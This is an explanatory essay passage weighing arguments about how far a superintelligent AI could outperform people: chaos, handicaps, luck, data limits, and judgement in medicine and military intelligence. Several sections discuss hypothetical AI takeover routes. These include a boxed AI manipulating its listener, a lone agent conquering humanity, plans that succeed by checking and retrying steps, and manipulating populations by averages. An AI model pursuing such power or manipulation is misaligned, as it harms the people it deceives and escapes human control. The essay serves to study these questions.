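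Some of the failures may have been unavoidable with only 15 experiments. The test also assigned each control's effect at random, which made background knowledge unreliable. In a real greenhouse, someone who knows what fertiliser does can rule out many explanations before running any experiments. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can use broad knowledge to draw up a realistic list of states, the skill Dominitz and Manski care about most.

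### If AI only matched people at choosing assumptions

Even if Dominitz and Manski are right, and AI never becomes better than people at finding credible assumptions, it could still make better decisions, because people who accept the same assumptions often choose badly. When hospital records could not show which of two treatments was better, giving everyone B risked a regret of 0.55, while the best split between the treatments risked only about 0.25. An AI that found this split would give the health service a better policy, though Dominitz and Manski might say it was only calculating.

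An AI could also make the rare skill of finding credible assumptions more widely available. The few people who are very good at it can each work on only a few problems. Copies of an AI that matched them could work on every hospital's records at once, and in most hospitals would do better than whoever does that work now. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies can also share what they learn much faster than people can. But copies share blind spots too, so a thousand of them may all overlook the same possible state.

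### What chaos rules out

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to illustrate how much an AI could outperform people. At tic-tac-toe, almost anyone can learn to force a draw, so a superintelligence would have no advantage. At chess, computers have been better than the best people since 1997. At pinball, better prediction helps very little, but an AI could still win by reacting faster or, like professional players, by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. A tight limit on prediction therefore does not imply an equally tight limit on performance at the whole task.

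Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the page, uses chaos to reject stories in which an AI succeeds by predicting a long chain of events. In one, a machine locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which eventually leads to factories capable of killing everyone. Heninger calls such stories ridiculous because no intelligence could predict every link in the chain.

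He is right about plans of this kind. Even if each of 20 steps had a 90% chance of going as predicted, the whole plan would work only 12% of the time. But few sensible plans are like this. If the planner could check the result of each step and retry once after a failure, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole plan 82% of the time. People landed on the Moon without being able to predict the weather a month ahead, because they could wait for a suitable day to launch and correct the spacecraft's course on the way.

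Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. If tiny differences between two brains grow quickly, a superintelligence could not simulate someone and test which words would persuade them. This might protect a particular person from precise, long-term control, but it does much less to protect a population, because a manipulator can often rely on averages. A fraudster whose message fools one person in 1,000 can send it to a million people and expect about 1,000 victims, without knowing in advance who they will be.

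Heninger and Johnson write that there are undoubtedly many tasks with "ample headroom above humans". Neither argument shows that a superintelligence would generally outperform people by only a little.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction is impossible and people have to rely on rules of thumb. A chief executive with AI advisers might therefore run a company about as well as an advanced AI could. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

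Another explanation, from Heninger, is that chief executives may also need charisma, and companies that select for it may have to accept less intelligence, even if both are useful. He adds that working out good rules of thumb is difficult, and doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Many things people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable. The Swedish data also cover only the human range of ability, so they are weak evidence about anything far beyond it.

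### Handicaps and games nobody can win

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel imagines a machine 100 times as smart as people at everything they do. He argues that it could not cure cancer without experiments, because nobody can solve a problem without enough data about it. He also argues that small disadvantages would often be enough to make it lose, so that an ordinary player could beat it at chess if the machine started with only its king and pawns. He thinks great players of the strategy game StarCraft would probably beat it consistently with a 30-second head start.

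Hoel then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat all of humanity. He compares it to a StarCraft game in which the superintelligence starts with a single drone and its opponents' bases cover the map. He says the agent can't win consistently, however clever it is.

These examples show that a large enough handicap can outweigh skill, but not how large a handicap a superintelligence would have. The chess handicap is large, since it removes the queen and all the rooks, bishops and knights. Conquer the World assumes that the superintelligence starts alone, with almost nothing. One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective replied that people are more likely to hand over their decisions willingly, because the AI makes better decisions than they do. In that case, the AI could gain a lot of power without defeating anyone.

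Hoel also asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather. Forecasts for next week are often useful, but another reader gave a better answer by pointing out that nobody needs a forecast for a plan that works in any weather.

A superintelligence could also decline to play games it can't win. Hoel himself says it would recognise a hopeless situation. It could then work on problems where better reasoning makes a large difference, such as designing materials or finding flaws in software. A person who wanted to limit its power would have to keep it from working on any such problems, which is much harder than finding one game it would lose.

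Luck is a better argument against relying on intelligence, but it matters less when there are many decisions. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets is hard to distinguish from a guesser over a few bets, but will probably come out ahead over thousands.

| Number of bets | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

If this person stakes 4% of their money on each bet, 10,000 bets would typically multiply it by about 3,000. An edge that looks trivial in a single decision can therefore lead to a great deal of power.

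The table assumes that the bets are independent and that nobody reacts to the winner's success. In a market, other traders may copy a successful strategy until it stops working. Repetition also doesn't help someone who relies on the same false assumption each time. If a health service wrongly assumes that outcomes are missing at random and picks the worse treatment, the number of missed cures grows with every patient it treats. And when a government has to decide only once whether to go to war, its luck can't average out over repeated decisions.

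### Are people's mental limits what holds them back?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that AI will become far more capable than it was in 2025. But they think human mental limits rarely matter enough for AI to outperform people by as much as it does at chess. Where superhuman speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

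Narayanan and Kapoor also think that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but much more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with its help.

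Comparing an AI with people who use it can hide a very large lead. A chess player who copies every move from a computer plays as well as the computer but contributes nothing. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To avoid this, they suggest comparing a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An AI could be far ahead of such a group and still have no lead over people who use it.

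The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance very quickly, accepts in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that some errors are unavoidable, but sees no reason to think that people have reached the limit. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. An observer in 2010 might have thought the same of individual superforecasters, and one in 2020 of teams of superforecasters. Evolution also did not select people for their scores in forecasting contests, so it would be a coincidence if the human level were the highest possible.

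This is a good reason not to treat today's record as the limit. But records can keep improving both near a limit and far from it, so past improvement doesn't show how much room remains. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room for improvement, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. "Already" is premature for forecasting, since no AI had clearly beaten trained teams by late 2026. Persuasion is harder to judge because participants in the tests often have little to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, but many people donate such amounts without being persuaded by an AI. An AI that succeeds in this test may still be unable to persuade people to do something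 that would ruin them.

### Questions to ask about superhuman judgement

When someone claims that an AI has better judgement than people, it helps to ask which data the AI used. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic made to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in the company's tests the tool had information that it would not have when hospitals needed a warning.

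*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) describes two failures of judgement in military intelligence. In 1962 the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like it. Before the war of 1973, by contrast, there was ample evidence that Egypt intended to cross the Suez Canal, but the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that it would not. A better reasoner could have recognised the danger to Israel from the existing evidence. In the Cuban case, it could have kept missiles on the list of possibilities and asked for another flight, but it could not have seen them without new photographs.

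The claim also depends on what the AI is compared with. An AI may beat a doctor working alone but not a doctor who uses a simple score, and a bot may beat most forecasters but not someone who copies the market price. The list of options matters too, as the plan of giving A first and then B showed. Brenner notes that in 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. An adviser limited to the scenarios those officers accepted would not have helped much.

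How much improvement is still possible also matters. If doctors already score 0.75 with the blood test, a superintelligence can add at most 0.01, and any larger gain would have to come from other data or other options. Outside textbook examples, the best possible score may be unknown, but a claim of improvement should include some evidence about it. A long period without progress is weak evidence that little improvement is possible, as the hurricane forecasts showed.

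A doctor who follows the 95% test will cure more patients than a superintelligence that has only the blood test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for better data to slow AI down, because much valuable knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials and tests of economic policy. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

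The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive within months, some after ten or twenty hours of practice, so better learners may need far fewer experiments. Those teenagers already have more than a decade of experience of how objects and people move, however. The project adds that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, from which an efficient learner might discover a lot about society. But these conversations come from people who chose to use ChatGPT, and they don't show what would have happened under a different tax or medical treatment. To learn that, an AI would need an experiment, a useful accident such as a rule that applies in one town but not the next, or an assumption that connects the conversations to the answer. Hospitals, companies and governments will often control access to such evidence, and they can refuse to share their records or run the experiment.
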